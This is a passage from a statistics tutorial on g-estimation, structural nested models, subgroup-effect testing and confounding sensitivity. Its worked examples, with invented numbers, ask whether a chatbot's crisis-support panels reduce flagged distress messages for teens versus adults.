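This is the outcome residual minus γ times the intervention residual. With q set to the modifiers, solving the equation is equivalent to least-squares regression of residuals on residuals. Vansteelandt and Joffe make the more general point that a structural mean model, together with the assumption about assignment, places the same restrictions on the data as a regression in which the covariates enter through an unrestricted function.

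The estimates are therefore the same as before. With both population and risk in γ, g-estimation gives −2, 0 and −8. With only population in γ, it gives −7.9 for adults and −4.1 for teens, so defining the effect causally does not remove that false gap.

The two versions can give different estimates when the propensity score is wrong. Suppose an analyst has the correct m for high-risk teens, 31%, but uses a propensity score of 0.5. The residual regression then gives −3.6 points, whereas g-estimation with the correct h gave −10. They differ because m(X) − e(X)γ(X; ψ) equals h(X) only if e is correct. Double robustness therefore requires a separate model for h, usually fitted to accounts without the panel, which in this group means using 1,000 accounts instead of 10,000.

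### An effect on those who were treated

Since γ is an effect among the treated, estimating it requires only the weaker assumption about assignment, which concerns only Y(0). Vansteelandt and Joffe find it hard to imagine cases where this assumption holds and the stronger one fails, except possibly when people choose a treatment because they expect it to help them.

ChatGPT's trusted-contact feature could be such a case. Two users might fare equally badly without it, but only one has a friend who would phone within the hour. If only that user adds their friend as a contact, γ is correct as the benefit to people who set the feature up, but it would exaggerate the benefit of enrolling everyone else.

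Comparing doses requires similar care. If some users saw two panels and others saw six, γ gives the effect of two panels on the people who got two and the effect of six on the people who got six. Vansteelandt and Joffe warn against interpreting the difference between these effects as the effect of four more panels, because the two groups may respond differently even when their recorded characteristics are the same.

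### Ratios for rare outcomes

Suppose that 0.05% of low-risk accounts and 2% of high-risk accounts would send a message with explicit suicidal intent in a given week. An additive effect of −0.2 points in both groups is impossible, because it would give the low-risk group a negative rate. A ratio of 0.8 is possible in both. A multiplicative structural mean model therefore uses

E[Y(1) | A = 1, X] / E[Y(0) | A = 1, X] = exp(γ(X; ψ)),

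and g-estimation uses H(ψ) = Y·exp(−Aγ(X; ψ)). Among the invented high-risk accounts the ratio is 0.75. Dividing each recipient's outcome by 0.75 raises the average from 30% back to 40%, the rate without the panel.

Ratios can also produce impossible rates when outcomes are common. Doubling a baseline risk of 60% gives 120%. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2017), in *Congenial Causal Inference with Binary Structural Nested Mean Models*, explain that this undermines double robustness, because a model for the baseline risk and a formula for the effect may contradict each other. Richardson, Robins and Wang had already avoided this problem for a single treatment by modelling the product of the odds of the outcome with and without treatment, instead of the baseline risk. Any value of this product is compatible with any risk ratio, so the two models can't conflict.

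A logistic model keeps every probability between 0 and 1, but even in a randomised trial, where e is known exactly, it doesn't guarantee a consistent estimate without further modelling assumptions. The odds ratio for a combined population also need not be an average of the odds ratios in its groups. If a panel halves the odds in two equally large groups with baseline risks of 10% and 50%, it reduces the odds in the combined population by only 44%.

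When the outcome is the time until the next flagged message, an analyst can fit a multiplicative model with ordinary regression software, as Seaman, Keogh and colleagues (2021) showed in *Using generalized linear models to implement g-estimation for survival data*. The analyst divides the follow-up into perhaps 20 short intervals and gives each account one row for every interval it reaches without the event. A propensity model with time as an extra covariate then supplies the intervention residual, and the method requires this model to be correct. Finally, the analyst fits a gamma regression with a log link and no intercept, in which the outcome is whether the account got through the interval without the event and the predictor is the residual. On data from the UK Cystic Fibrosis Registry, the results were close to those from custom software.

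### When the first panel changes who gets the second

So far we have considered only one decision per account. In a real log, a distressed user may see panels for weeks, and each panel can change the risk score that triggers the next one.

Vansteelandt and Joffe describe the same problem in kidney patients on dialysis. These patients are often anaemic, and doctors treat the anaemia with a drug that raises the red blood cell count. Doctors give a higher dose after a low count, and sicker patients tend to have lower counts, so the count confounds the effect of the next dose. The count is also partly a result of the previous dose.

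A new invented example has 20,000 accounts and two panels. The company shows the first panel, A1, to a random half. Let L be 1 if the account has a high risk score the next day. The first panel lowers the share of such accounts from 60% to 40%. The company then shows a second panel, A2, to 80% of accounts with L = 1 and 20% of the others, at random within each group. The mean outcome is

0.10 + 0.30L − 0.05A2.

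The second panel therefore lowers the rate of further flagged messages by 5 points, and the first panel works only by lowering L.

| First panel | Later risk | Accounts with second panel | Of these, flagged again | Accounts without second panel | Of these, flagged again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | High | 4,800 | 1,680 (35%) | 1,200 | 480 (40%) |
| No | Low | 800 | 40 (5%) | 3,200 | 320 (10%) |
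| Yes | High | 3,200 | 1,120 (35%) | 800 | 320 (40%) |
| Yes | Low | 1,200 | 60 (5%) | 4,800 | 480 (10%) |

An analyst might put both panels into one regression, with or without the later risk score. Neither version gets both effects right:

| Method | Effect of first panel, in points | Effect of second panel, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Regression without L | −3.9 | +12.5 |
| Regression with L | 0.0 | −5.0 |
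| G-estimation | −6.0 | −5.0 |

If the regression omits L, the second panel looks harmful because 80% of the accounts that got it were at high risk, compared with 20% of those that didn't. The estimate for the first panel is also wrong, even though the company randomised it, because the regression compares accounts with the same second-panel status, which depends on risk. Among accounts with the second panel, 86% of those without the first panel were at high risk, compared with 73% of those with it. This gap is 13 points instead of the true 20, so the regression underestimates the first panel's benefit.

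Including L corrects the estimate for the second panel but makes the estimate for the first panel wrong. The first panel works only by lowering later risk, and the regression now compares accounts with the same later risk, so the first panel's coefficient leaves out its entire effect.

Adjusting for L can even make a panel that doesn't affect the final outcome look harmful. Suppose instead that half the users are in a crisis outside the chat, which the log doesn't record. Without the first panel, 90% of these users and 30% of the others have a high score the next day. With it, 70% and 10% do, so the overall shares are still 60% and 40%. Suppose also that neither panel affects the final outcome, which is 40% for users in crisis and 10% for everyone else. Among high scorers, 75% of those without the first panel are in crisis and 87.5% of those with it are, because the panel moves most of the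 users who aren't in crisis out of this group. The same 12.5-point gap appears among low scorers. A regression that includes L therefore estimates that the panel raises the outcome by 3.75 points.

G-estimation correctly gives zero here, although nobody recorded the crisis, because the crisis affects who gets the second panel only through L, which is in the log. Wang and colleagues describe the same structure with a mother's stress as the treatment, her child's illness as L, and the child's unrecorded immune status as the common cause.

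### Working backwards from the last panel

A structural nested mean model has one effect formula per decision. Let Y(a1, a2) be the outcome with the first panel set to a1 and the second to a2. The two formulas are

E[Y(A1, 1) − Y(A1, 0) | X, A1, L, A2 = 1] = γ2(X, A1, L; ψ)

E[Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | X, A1 = 1] = γ1(X; ψ).

Statisticians call each one a blip because it is the effect of one more round of treatment with none after it. The model is "nested" because each later formula applies to a subgroup of the accounts in the earlier one, defined by what has happened since.

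The analyst starts with the second panel, which is an ordinary single-intervention problem with A1 and L as two more covariates. G-estimation gives −5.0 points.

We then remove the second panel's effect from the outcomes. Of the 10,000 accounts without the first panel, 2,520 sent another flagged message and 5,600 got the second panel. Without the second panel, another 280 accounts (5% of 5,600) would have sent one, for a total of 2,800, or 28%. Of the 10,000 accounts with the first panel, 1,980 sent another flagged message and 4,400 got the second panel. Adding back 220 accounts (5% of 4,400) gives 2,200, or 22%.

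The last step compares these two rates and leaves L out. The difference is −6.0 points, the true effect of the first panel when no second panel follows.

This works if assignment is as good as random at *each* decision, given everything recorded up to then. Epidemiologists call this assumption sequential ignorability. For the second panel, the log must include the risk score at that moment and any other input the trigger used, including traces of the first panel. Overlap must also hold at each decision.

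### Which effect of the first panel?

Subtracting the raw rates in the two randomised halves gives 19.8% − 25.2% = −5.4 points. This is also a correct measure of the first panel's effect when the company keeps its usual rule for the second panel. The first panel reduces the share of accounts that get the second one from 56% to 44%. The second panel would have lowered the rate by 5 points among that 12% of accounts, so the total reduction is 0.12 × 5 = 0.6 points smaller than it would be if the first panel didn't change how many accounts got the second.

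The estimate of −5.4 suits a team deciding whether to keep the first panel in the current product, and −6.0 suits a team that might offer only one panel. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) translates between the terms that causal inference and reinforcement learning use for such problems. In reinforcement learning, the rule that produced the data is the logging policy and the rule under study is the target policy. Here the existing trigger for the second panel is the logging policy, and "no second panel" is part of the target policy.

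The distinction affects comparisons of populations. Suppose the numbers above describe adults, and both panels work the same way for teens. If the company shows the second panel to 80% of teens whatever their later risk, the first panel doesn't change which teens get the second. Its effect under current practice is then −6.0 points for teens and −5.4 for adults. This difference comes entirely from the rule for showing the second panel, not from how well either population responds to the panels.

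### Modifiers that change over time

A second panel may help people who are still at high risk more than people who have calmed down. Since L is known before the company decides about the second panel, it can be a modifier in the second formula:

γ2 = ψ0 + ψ1·S + ψ2·L.

Here ψ1 compares teens and adults who have the same risk score at the second decision. γ1 can't include L, because L is not yet known when the first panel appears.

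Leaving L out of γ2 can also bias the estimate for the first panel. If the second panel instead lowers the outcome by 9 points when L = 1 and by 1 point when L = 0, an analyst who assumes a constant effect will estimate the average, −5.0. Removing that average effect from every account's outcome undoes too little of the benefit for high-risk accounts and too much for low-risk ones. These errors don't cancel, because the first panel changes how many accounts are in each group, so the first panel's estimated effect is −5.2 instead of −6.0. With ten panels, a mistake about the tenth panel's effect can bias the estimates for all nine earlier panels.

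Marginal structural models, the more popular method for repeated treatments, can't show how an effect varies with a characteristic that changes over time. They model the average outcome under each sequence of treatments and weight every account by 1 divided by the probability of the sequence it received. These weights can become extreme. For example, an account that had a 20% chance of getting the treatment it received at each of five decisions has a weight of 3,125. G-estimation avoids multiplying these probabilities and gives little weight to accounts whose treatment was nearly certain, but it requires the analyst to get the effect formulas right.

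Another alternative, g-computation, models how L responds to the first panel and how Y depends on everything before it, then simulates each sequence of panels. Wang and colleagues warn that this method can find an effect where none exists. Even if no panel affects anyone's final outcome, Y will generally be associated with the panels once its model includes L, as in the unrecorded-crisis example. If the models for L and Y are even slightly wrong, these associations may not cancel exactly, and with a large enough log the estimated effect will then almost always be statistically significant. A structural nested model avoids this problem because setting all its coefficients to zero always correctly describes no effect.

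Predicting the result of a new policy requires more assumptions than estimating the blips. Vansteelandt and Joffe show that the analyst must also assume that accounts with the same history would respond alike to a panel, whether or not they were shown one. If the second panel's effect depends on L, the analyst also needs a model of how the first panel changes L to predict the outcome of a new two-panel policy.

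### Machine-learning versions

Older doubly robust forms of g-estimation are awkward to combine with machine learning. The analyst has to predict H(ψ) from the covariates, but H(ψ) depends on the coefficients being estimated. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Dynamic Treatment Effects via g-Estimation* (Lewis and Syrgkanis, 2020) removes this circularity by extending Robinson's residual regression to repeated treatments.

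At each decision, their method uses only the history up to that point to predict the final outcome, the current treatment and every later treatment, with cross-fitting. None of these predictions depends on ψ. The analyst then works backwards from the last decision with the residuals. In the original two-panel example, the second step gives −5.0 as before. For the first panel, the overall outcome rate is 22.5% and half of all accounts get the second panel, so the average residuals are:

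| First panel | Outcome residual, in points | Second-panel residual | Outcome residual with second panel's effect removed, in points | First-panel residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | +2.7 | +0.06 | +3.0 | −0.5 |
| Yes | −2.7 | −0.06 | −3.0 | +0.5 |

The slope is −3.0 divided by 0.5, or −6.0 points.

Lewis and Syrgkanis proved that ordinary confidence intervals are valid for these estimates if the machine-learning predictions are accurate enough, every decision satisfies the assumption about assignment and the effect formulas are right. Their equations are Neyman orthogonal, so small prediction errors have little effect on the estimates, but they acknowledge that this is a weaker property than double robustness. For example, with a badly wrong propensity score, the residual regression gave a wrong estimate of −3.6 for high-risk teens even though its outcome model was perfect.

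They also studied how errors build up over many decisions. The possible error can grow exponentially with the number of decisions if chance variation in one treatment has a strong and lasting influence on all later treatments, but it grows much more slowly if that influence fades. A panel that leaves a permanent note on the account would be a difficult case, because the note affects every later trigger.

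The paper's dynamic version of the R-learner is probably its most useful part for comparing populations. It lets the effect of each treatment depend in any way on fixed characteristics such as age group or language. The analyst still has to specify a formula for how the effect depends on modifiers that change over time, although Lewis and Syrgkanis provide a form of the lasso that can choose among many candidate terms.

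*DeepBlip* (Ma, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2025) replaces the formulas with a neural network that can take an account's whole history as input. Working backwards would normally require training a separate network for each decision. *DeepBlip* instead trains one network that produces two copies of all the effects at every training step. Training adjusts one copy and holds the other fixed, using the fixed copy to remove the effects of later treatments. Ma and colleagues report better predictions than earlier methods on several clinical datasets.

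DeepBlip needs sequential ignorability and overlap. Its basic form also assumes that each treatment's effect can depend on the history before the sequence started, but not on what happens during the sequence. If the sequence starts with the first panel, the model doesn't allow the second panel's effect to vary with L. When the true effect does vary with L, as in the example with effects of −9 and −1, this assumption leads to the same kind of error as assuming a constant effect.

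Never showing panels again is an odd baseline for a company that will certainly keep showing some. *Structural Nested Mean Models for Modified Treatment Policies* (Shahn, 2025) allows policies that adjust the treatment a unit would otherwise have received. In one example, the policy raises patients' adherence to a medicine to a minimum level and makes no change for patients already above it. A chatbot company could similarly study a weekly cap on panels per user. Each blip would then be the effect of continuing current practice for one more period before starting the cap, rather than starting it immediately.

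Shahn's overlap condition is weaker than the usual one. If a certain kind of user gets six panels a week and the cap is four, the log must include some users of that kind who received four, but it doesn't need to include any who received none. His main version assumes that the log records all confounders at each decision. He also gives a version that relies on parallel trends, the assumption that groups would have changed in the same way over time without the difference in treatment.

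Garriga, Mesinovic and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Robust Learning of Heterogeneous Survival Treatment Effects under Time-Varying Treatments*, deal with time until an event when some people drop out. They estimate the effects of prescribing treatment for a limited period and then letting care follow its usual course. They don't use blips. For a chatbot, that could mean comparing two panel policies over a fortnight and then following the accounts for several months under normal practice. The analysis has to adjust repeatedly for the reasons users got panels and the reasons they left, so the log must record both.

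## Testing whether the difference between populations is real

Even if a panel affects teens and adults identically, the two estimated effects will differ a little by chance, so the analyst has to test the difference itself. Suppose the estimated effect is −6 points among adults and −3 among teens, each with a standard error of 2. The difference is 3 points with a standard error of 2.8, and if the true effects were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large in 29% of logs. These estimates therefore don't show that the panel works only for adults, even though the adult effect is statistically significant and the teen effect is not.

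Statisticians call an effect that differs between groups an interaction. A post on the research-methods blog Data Colada lists this mistake as a likely reason so many small studies seem to find interactions. Comparing confidence intervals by eye can lead to the opposite mistake, missing a real difference. If both standard errors were 1, the two 95% intervals would overlap, yet the difference would be more than two standard errors from zero.

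### The standard error of a difference

When the effect formula contains only the population, the residual regression fits one slope per population. The standard error of each slope is

√(Σ V̂²û²) / Σ V̂²,

where the sums run over that population's accounts, V̂ is the estimated intervention residual, and û is what remains of the outcome residual after subtracting the slope times V̂. Xu and colleagues give the same formula for a single constant effect. If nobody belongs to both populations, the standard error of the difference is

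√(SE²(teens) + SE²(adults)).

In the invented example, the two effect estimates have standard errors of 0.60 and 0.74 points, so their difference has a standard error of 0.95. The false 3.8-point gap, which appears when the effect formula omits risk, is about four standard errors from zero. A larger log with the same assignment rates would have the same false gap on average, and with ten times as many accounts the gap would be more than twelve standard errors from zero.

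So the test should use an estimate of the right difference, such as the difference between the two AIPW averages or β1 from a regression that includes risk. Either has a standard error of about 1.1 points here.

### Why differences need so much data

An effect estimated from half the log has a standard error √2 times as large as one estimated from the whole log. Subtracting one half's estimate from the other's multiplies the standard error by √2 again, so the difference has twice the standard error of the overall average. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, also assumes that this difference, the interaction, is half as large as the main effect. The ratio of the interaction to its standard error is then a quarter of the main effect's ratio. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size,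 detecting the interaction takes 16 times as much data.

Power is the chance of a significant result when the effect is real. With the invented assignment rates and AIPW, detecting an average effect of −6 points with 80% power takes about 2,600 accounts. Detecting a 3-point difference between teens and adults takes about 41,000, and a 1-point difference takes about 370,000.

Studies that are too small also overestimate the interactions they detect. A study with 80% power to detect the main effect has about 11% power to detect an interaction half as large. When it does find a significant interaction, the estimate is on average about three and a half times the true size.

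These figures assume two populations of equal size. If 5% of accounts write in Portuguese, the team needs about five times as many accounts in total to compare them with everyone else as precisely. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* explains that the number needed also depends on the pattern of effects. If a panel lowered the outcome by 6 points in adults and raised it by 6 in teens, the difference would be easy to detect with about 2,600 accounts. It is much harder to show that a panel helps both groups but helps one less, which is probably the more common case.

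A non-significant difference therefore doesn't show that two populations respond alike. With a standard error of 1.1 points, an estimated difference of zero has a 95% interval from about −2.2 to +2.2 points. The panel could still work a third better, or a third worse, for teens than for adults. The interval is more useful to a safety team than the p-value because it shows this range.

### Several conversations from one user

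The formula above treats rows as independent. If the rows are conversations, one person may supply fifty of them. The remedy is to add up V̂û over all of a user's rows before squaring, which gives clustered standard errors:

√(Σ over users of (Σ V̂û)²) / Σ V̂².

Suppose that every user has ten conversations, that teen protections cover all ten or none, and that the outcome residuals of one user's conversations have a correlation of 0.3. The true variance is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times what the first formula gives. The true standard error is therefore 1.9 times as large, so a gap that looks almost three standard errors from zero is actually about one and a half. If protections were instead assigned independently at random to each conversation, clustering would hardly matter, because V in one conversation would be unrelated to V in the next.

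Each cluster has to be at least as large as the unit to which the company assigned the intervention. If the company switched a feature on for some countries and not others, a log of twelve countries has twelve clusters, even if it covers millions of users. Clustering also handles people who belong to both populations, such as users who write in two languages, provided one regression covers both populations.

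As before, all of a user's records should stay in the same fold. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example where a model's accuracy on brain recordings fell from 97.0% to 71.0% once the test data contained only people who were not in the training data. In another example, accuracy on eye scans fell from 95.0% to 81.5% once both eyes of each patient were kept on the same side of the split. People are probably at least as recognisable from their writing as from brain recordings or eye scans.

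### When one account's panel affects another account

The analysis so far assumes that one account's panel doesn't affect another account's outcome. Such an effect is called interference, and clustering by user doesn't deal with it. For example, a helpline might be able to answer only 900 calls a week. Say every panel leads to a call, and a panel lowers the outcome by 6 points only if someone answers. With 1,000 panels a week, 90% of callers get through and the average effect is −5.4 points. With 2,000 panels, 45% get through and the average effect is −2.7 points, so doubling the number of panels prevents no additional flagged messages.

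Hays and Raghavan (2025), in *Double Machine Learning for Causal Inference under Shared-State Interference*, study cases like this, where people affect each other only through a recorded shared state, such as a queue, a price or a recommendation system's output. Users arrive one at a time. Each user's outcome depends on their characteristics, their treatment and the current state. The state then changes in response to what happened.

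The average direct effect compares treating and not treating one person while everyone else's chances of treatment stay the same. In the helpline example, it is −5.4 points at the current volume. The global average treatment effect compares treating everyone with treating no one, and a company needs it when deciding on a full launch. Populations can differ in one effect but not the other. If the English helpline has spare staff and the Portuguese one has a queue, the direct effects will differ even though speakers of both languages respond identically to an answered call.

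Hays and Raghavan warn that adding the queue length to X and otherwise keeping the same analysis can give a wrong estimate or a wrong standard error, depending on which effect the analyst wants. Random folds are also no longer independent, since a user in one fold may have lengthened the queue for a user in another. Hays and Raghavan's method trains the nuisance functions on a separate, independent sample. If one arrival's influence disappears after a known number of later arrivals, splitting the log into blocks with gaps between them also works. For a chatbot, that might mean training on the March logs, skipping the first week of April and analysing the rest of the month.

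A safety classifier that the company retrains on users' reactions could also be a shared state, but its contents are much harder to record than the length of a queue.

### Searching many subgroups

A team that compares forty subgroups with everyone else has an 87% chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference even when no real difference exists, if the tests are independent. The simplest protection is to name a few comparisons before looking at the outcomes. For the other comparisons, dividing the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. With forty tests, a difference has to be at least about 3.2 standard errors from zero to count as significant.

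An analyst who names every comparison in advance will miss patterns that nobody expected. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *Fisher–Schultz Lecture*, let the analyst search for varying effects with any machine learning method, provided the analyst then checks the result on data that the search did not use. They still advise naming important comparisons in advance, because a general search needs a larger sample to detect the same difference. Their methods are for randomised experiments in which the analyst knows e(X), so applying them to logs requires the adjustments below.

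### Does the fitted effect predict anything in new data?

First, the analyst splits the users at random and fits τ̂(X) on one part. The *best linear predictor* test then asks how well τ̂ tracks the true effect in the other part. It uses the regression

Y = controls + b1·V + b2·V·(τ̂(X) − average τ̂) + error,

with each account weighted by 1/(e(X)(1 − e(X))). The coefficient b1 is the average effect, and b2 is the covariance between the true and predicted effects divided by the variance of the predicted ones. If b2 is 1, the predicted differences are the right size on average. If it is 0, either the effect does not vary or the model has failed to find out how. A value significantly above 0 shows that the effect varies and that τ̂ captures some of the variation.

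Suppose that, in the invented example, a model predicts an effect of −14 points for high-risk accounts and +2 for low-risk ones, when the true effects are −10 and −2. The predicted gap is twice the real one, so b2 is 0.5. Shrinking the predictions halfway towards their average of −6 makes them correct.

This correction matters most when the treatment's effect does not vary. Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated 1,000 people and a treatment with no effect on anyone. A random forest still predicted effects that varied from person to person. The test did not reject the hypothesis of no variation, and shrinking the predictions by the estimated b2 cut their typical error by 68%.

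The weights in this regression are easy to overlook, but they are essential in a log. Without them, the hard-to-predict accounts count more in the new data, as they did before, so the regression reproduces the false slopes of −7.9 for adults and −4.1 for teens. It then gives a b2 of 1, which looks like perfect confirmation. With the weights, the slope is −6.0 in both populations and b2 is 0. Because e(X) is not known in a log, an analyst can instead regress AIPW scores on τ̂, which also counts every account equally.

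Neither version can detect a missing confounder, because it biases both parts of the data in the same way.

*Sorted-group average effects* are easier to show to colleagues. The analyst ranks the test accounts by τ̂, divides them into perhaps five equal groups, and averages the AIPW scores in each. If the ranking is good, the averages should rise from group to group, and the usual test compares the top group with the bottom one. Finally, the analyst compares the makeup of those two groups. In the invented example, a model that had found the true pattern would put high-risk accounts in one and low-risk accounts in the other, with equal numbers of teens and adults in both. This would suggest investigating risk rather than age.

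### Testing a ranking

A company may only need to know whom to show the panel to first. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, test rankings directly, wherever they come from. For each share u of accounts, they calculate

TOC(u) = average benefit among the top share u − average benefit among everyone.

One summary of the targeting operator characteristic (TOC) curve is the area under it, called AUTOC. Another is the Qini coefficient, which multiplies TOC(u) by u before taking the area and so gives less weight to the top of the ranking. In simulations with 400 people, AUTOC was better at detecting effects confined to about a tenth of the population, and the Qini coefficient was better when effects varied across most of it.

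Benefit here is how many points the intervention takes off the rate of further flagged messages. When the invented accounts are ranked by risk, the top half have an average benefit of 10 points, compared with 6 overall. This ranking therefore has a TOC of 4 points at the top half, and its AUTOC is 2.8. Ranking adults ahead of teens, based on the false finding, gives zero for every measure.

The true benefits are unknown in a log, so the analyst replaces them with AIPW scores and calculates the measure on accounts that weren't used to build the ranking. To get a standard error, the analyst repeatedly draws a random half of these test accounts and recalculates the measure. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error. An estimate clearly above zero means that highly ranked people benefit more than average. As with b2, an estimate of zero can mean either that effects don't vary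 or that the ranking is poor.

Yadlowsky and colleagues applied this to two large trials of intensive blood-pressure treatment, with 9,069 and 4,535 patients. They tried five rankings, training those that needed it on one trial and testing them on the other, and found no significant variation in the treatment's effect in either trial. Earlier papers had reported such variation, but after corresponding with the earlier teams, Yadlowsky's team found problems in method or reporting that cast doubt on some of those findings. In an advertising dataset, with 320,000 people for training and as many for testing, both of the rankings they tried did clearly better than chance.

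Shi, Grotts and colleagues (2022), in *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework and Its Applications*, used similar curves at Snap to score models on 160 advertising experiments. Models trained on the previous 90 days of experiments averaged 0.53, compared with 0.43 for models trained on the previous 180 days under the same selection rules. Patterns in who responds may therefore go out of date within months, so a finding about last year's users probably needs a new test.

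### One split, many splits or every fold

Testing on only part of the data seems wasteful. Cross-fitting lets every fold serve for both training and testing, and it works well for average effects, but it can fail when the question is whether effects vary at all. Wager (2024), in *Sequential Validation of Treatment Heterogeneity*, compared three ways of combining the results from five folds in simulated experiments on 1,000 people:

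| Method | Significant results when there was no effect | Significant results when the effect varied |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the folds as independent | 9.68% | 83.40% |
| Take the median p-value | 0.16% | 21.14% |
| Test each fold using only earlier folds for training | 5.21% | 65.52% |

The first method should give 5% in the first column but gives nearly twice that. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (He and Yan, 2026) explains why. When the effect is constant, noise alone determines which accounts a model ranks highest. The noise in each fold helps to rank the accounts in the others, so the folds' results depend on each other. In the paper's simulations with one covariate, the false-alarm rate rose from 9.1% with two folds to 19.3% with fifty.

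Correcting the standard error isn't enough, because the test statistic doesn't follow a normal distribution. He and Yan's example meets every stated condition of a normality theorem in *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022), so the theorem can't be correct as stated. He and Yan find the correct threshold by simulating the ranking and the testing together, which kept the false alarm rate between 4.5% and 5.1%.

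A single split avoids this dependence, but the answer changes with the random seed, so a researcher can try several seeds and keep the most favourable result. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2025) simulated this with five seeds in *Reply to: Comments on "Fisher-Schultz Lecture"*. With a three-fold method that divides the data once, the estimated gap between the most and least affected halves was 0.14 too high on average. Taking the median over 100 random splits reduced this bias to 0.03. In their lecture, they recommend also taking the median for p-values and for each end of the confidence interval.

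A company with millions of accounts has enough data to use a simpler method. It can set aside the data from a random half of its users, agree on the test in writing, and then run that test once on the data it set aside.

### Outcomes that a classifier labels unequally well

In most logs, a classifier decides whether a message counts as risk-flagged. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases that it catches, and its specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone. If the true rate is p, the classifier reports a rate of

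(1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1)·p.

Subtracting the rate without the panel from the rate with it cancels the first term:

observed effect = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true effect.

Suppose the panel lowers the true rate from 25% to 19% in both English and Portuguese, and specificity is 0.99 in both. If sensitivity is 0.90 in English but 0.60 in Portuguese, the effect of −6.0 points appears as −5.3 in English and −3.5 in Portuguese. The panel then seems to help English speakers about 50% more than Portuguese speakers. With 400,000 accounts and the precision of the earlier example, this false gap of 1.8 points would be about five standard errors from zero.

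Classification errors distort ratios less here. The true risk ratio is 0.76, and the observed ratios are 0.77 in English and 0.78 in Portuguese, because missed cases lower both rates by about the same proportion. This holds only when the outcome is fairly common. If the panel lowered a rate of 0.20% to 0.15%, false alarms would far outnumber true cases, and even the English ratio would be observed as 0.96 instead of 0.75.

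All of this assumes that the classifier makes errors at the same rates with and without the panel. A user who saw the panel may write "I rang that suicide number and I'm fine", which a classifier could easily flag. If specificity fell from 0.99 to 0.97 among people who saw the panel, the panel would appear to raise a true rate of 20% by 1.6 percentage points even if it had no effect.

The company can correct the labels by having trained people read a random sample of accounts from each population. The sample must include accounts the classifier did not flag, since those contain the missed cases. One option is to estimate the classifier's sensitivity and specificity in each language and divide the observed effect by their sum minus 1. For Portuguese, −3.54 / 0.59 recovers −6.0. This correction still assumes that the classifier's error rates are the same with and without the panel.

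A better option is to correct the outcome itself. Let Ŷ be the classifier's label, Y the human one, Q = 1 if a person read the account, and π the known probability of selecting it. The corrected outcome is

Y* = Ŷ + Q(Y − Ŷ)/π.

With π = 0.1, a missed case in the sample gets a value of 10 and a false alarm gets −9, while unread accounts keep the classifier's label. Each error a reader finds therefore represents ten like it. Y* has the same average as the human label in every group, whatever errors the classifier makes, so the analyst can use it in place of Y in AIPW or the residual regression. This is a form of prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023.

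If people read only 10% of accounts, the standard error is roughly 1.6 times what full human labelling would give for English, and 2.5 times for Portuguese, where the classifier makes more mistakes. Reading half the Portuguese accounts would lower the Portuguese figure to about 1.25. The readers also have to label equally well in both languages, and users have to accept that strangers may read about their worst moments. If the company reads only the conversations of people who consent, the sample is no longer random.

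### Populations that a model has to guess

Errors in the population label usually make a real difference look smaller. *Treatment Effect Modification by Latent Classes* (Lan, Kallus and Chou, 2026) shows that when a model assigns people to groups, each group's estimated effect is a mixture of the groups' true effects. Suppose the effect is −8 points for teens and −4 for adults. If 80% of the accounts labelled "teen" and 5% of those labelled "adult" belong to teens, the estimates will be −7.2 and −4.2, a gap of 3 points instead of 4.

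If the error rates are known, the analyst can solve the two mixture equations for the true effects. Lan and colleagues do this in randomised experiments at Netflix, using each user's estimated probability of belonging to each group. Their method assumes that, within a true group, the effect doesn't depend on the behaviour used to predict the group. This assumption is doubtful for predicted age. An adult misclassified as a teenager may be someone who is online late at night, and a panel may well affect that person differently from other adults.

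## How much unrecorded confounding would overturn the result

Partially linear regression and structural mean models adjust only for the variables in X, so neither removes unmeasured confounding, no matter how good the learner is or how large the log is.

The classifier may react to a detail that the analyst's embeddings lose, such as a date the user has set. A bereavement, which makes further flagged messages more likely, is also a confounder if the user mentions the funeral, the classifier reacts to the mention, and X doesn't record it. Both confounders make the panel look less helpful than it is, because the treated group then includes more people who were already likely to do worse.

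Other accounts can have the opposite effect. Someone may keep a spare account for their darkest conversations and not open it for weeks at a time. That account is likely to trigger a panel and unlikely to send another flagged message within seven days, with or without the panel, so the analysis overstates how much the panel reduces flagged messages.

An analyst can calculate how strong unrecorded confounders would have to be to change the conclusion, even though the log can't show how strong they are. Few researchers do this. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, looked at 64 political science papers from 2017 that clearly described a causal strategy other than a randomised experiment, and found a formal sensitivity analysis in only four.

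### Deriving the bound

Suppose that one unrecorded variable, U, is the only missing confounder. Among accounts with the same A and X, the mean outcome rises by γ for each unit of U. Subtracting averages given X, as in Robinson's regression, leaves

Y − m(X) = θV + γŨ + ε,

where Ũ is the part of U that X doesn't predict. The analyst, who can't see U, regresses the left side on V alone and gets, on average,

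θ + γδ, where δ = E[VŨ] / E[V²].

The bias is therefore γδ. Cinelli and Hazlett call γ the confounder's impact and δ its imbalance. If U is a yes/no variable, δ is roughly how much more common it is among accounts with the panel than among similar accounts without it. For example, suppose having set a date makes another flagged message 20 percentage points more likely and is 15 points more common among accounts with the panel. The bias is then 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 points, so a true effect of −6 points appears as −3.

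That calculation is hard to do for something like distress, which has no natural unit. Cinelli and Hazlett remove the units by describing the confounder with two shares:

- R²_A is the share of the variation in who gets the panel, after accounting for X, that U explains.
- R²_Y is the share of the variation in the outcome, after accounting for X and A, that U explains.

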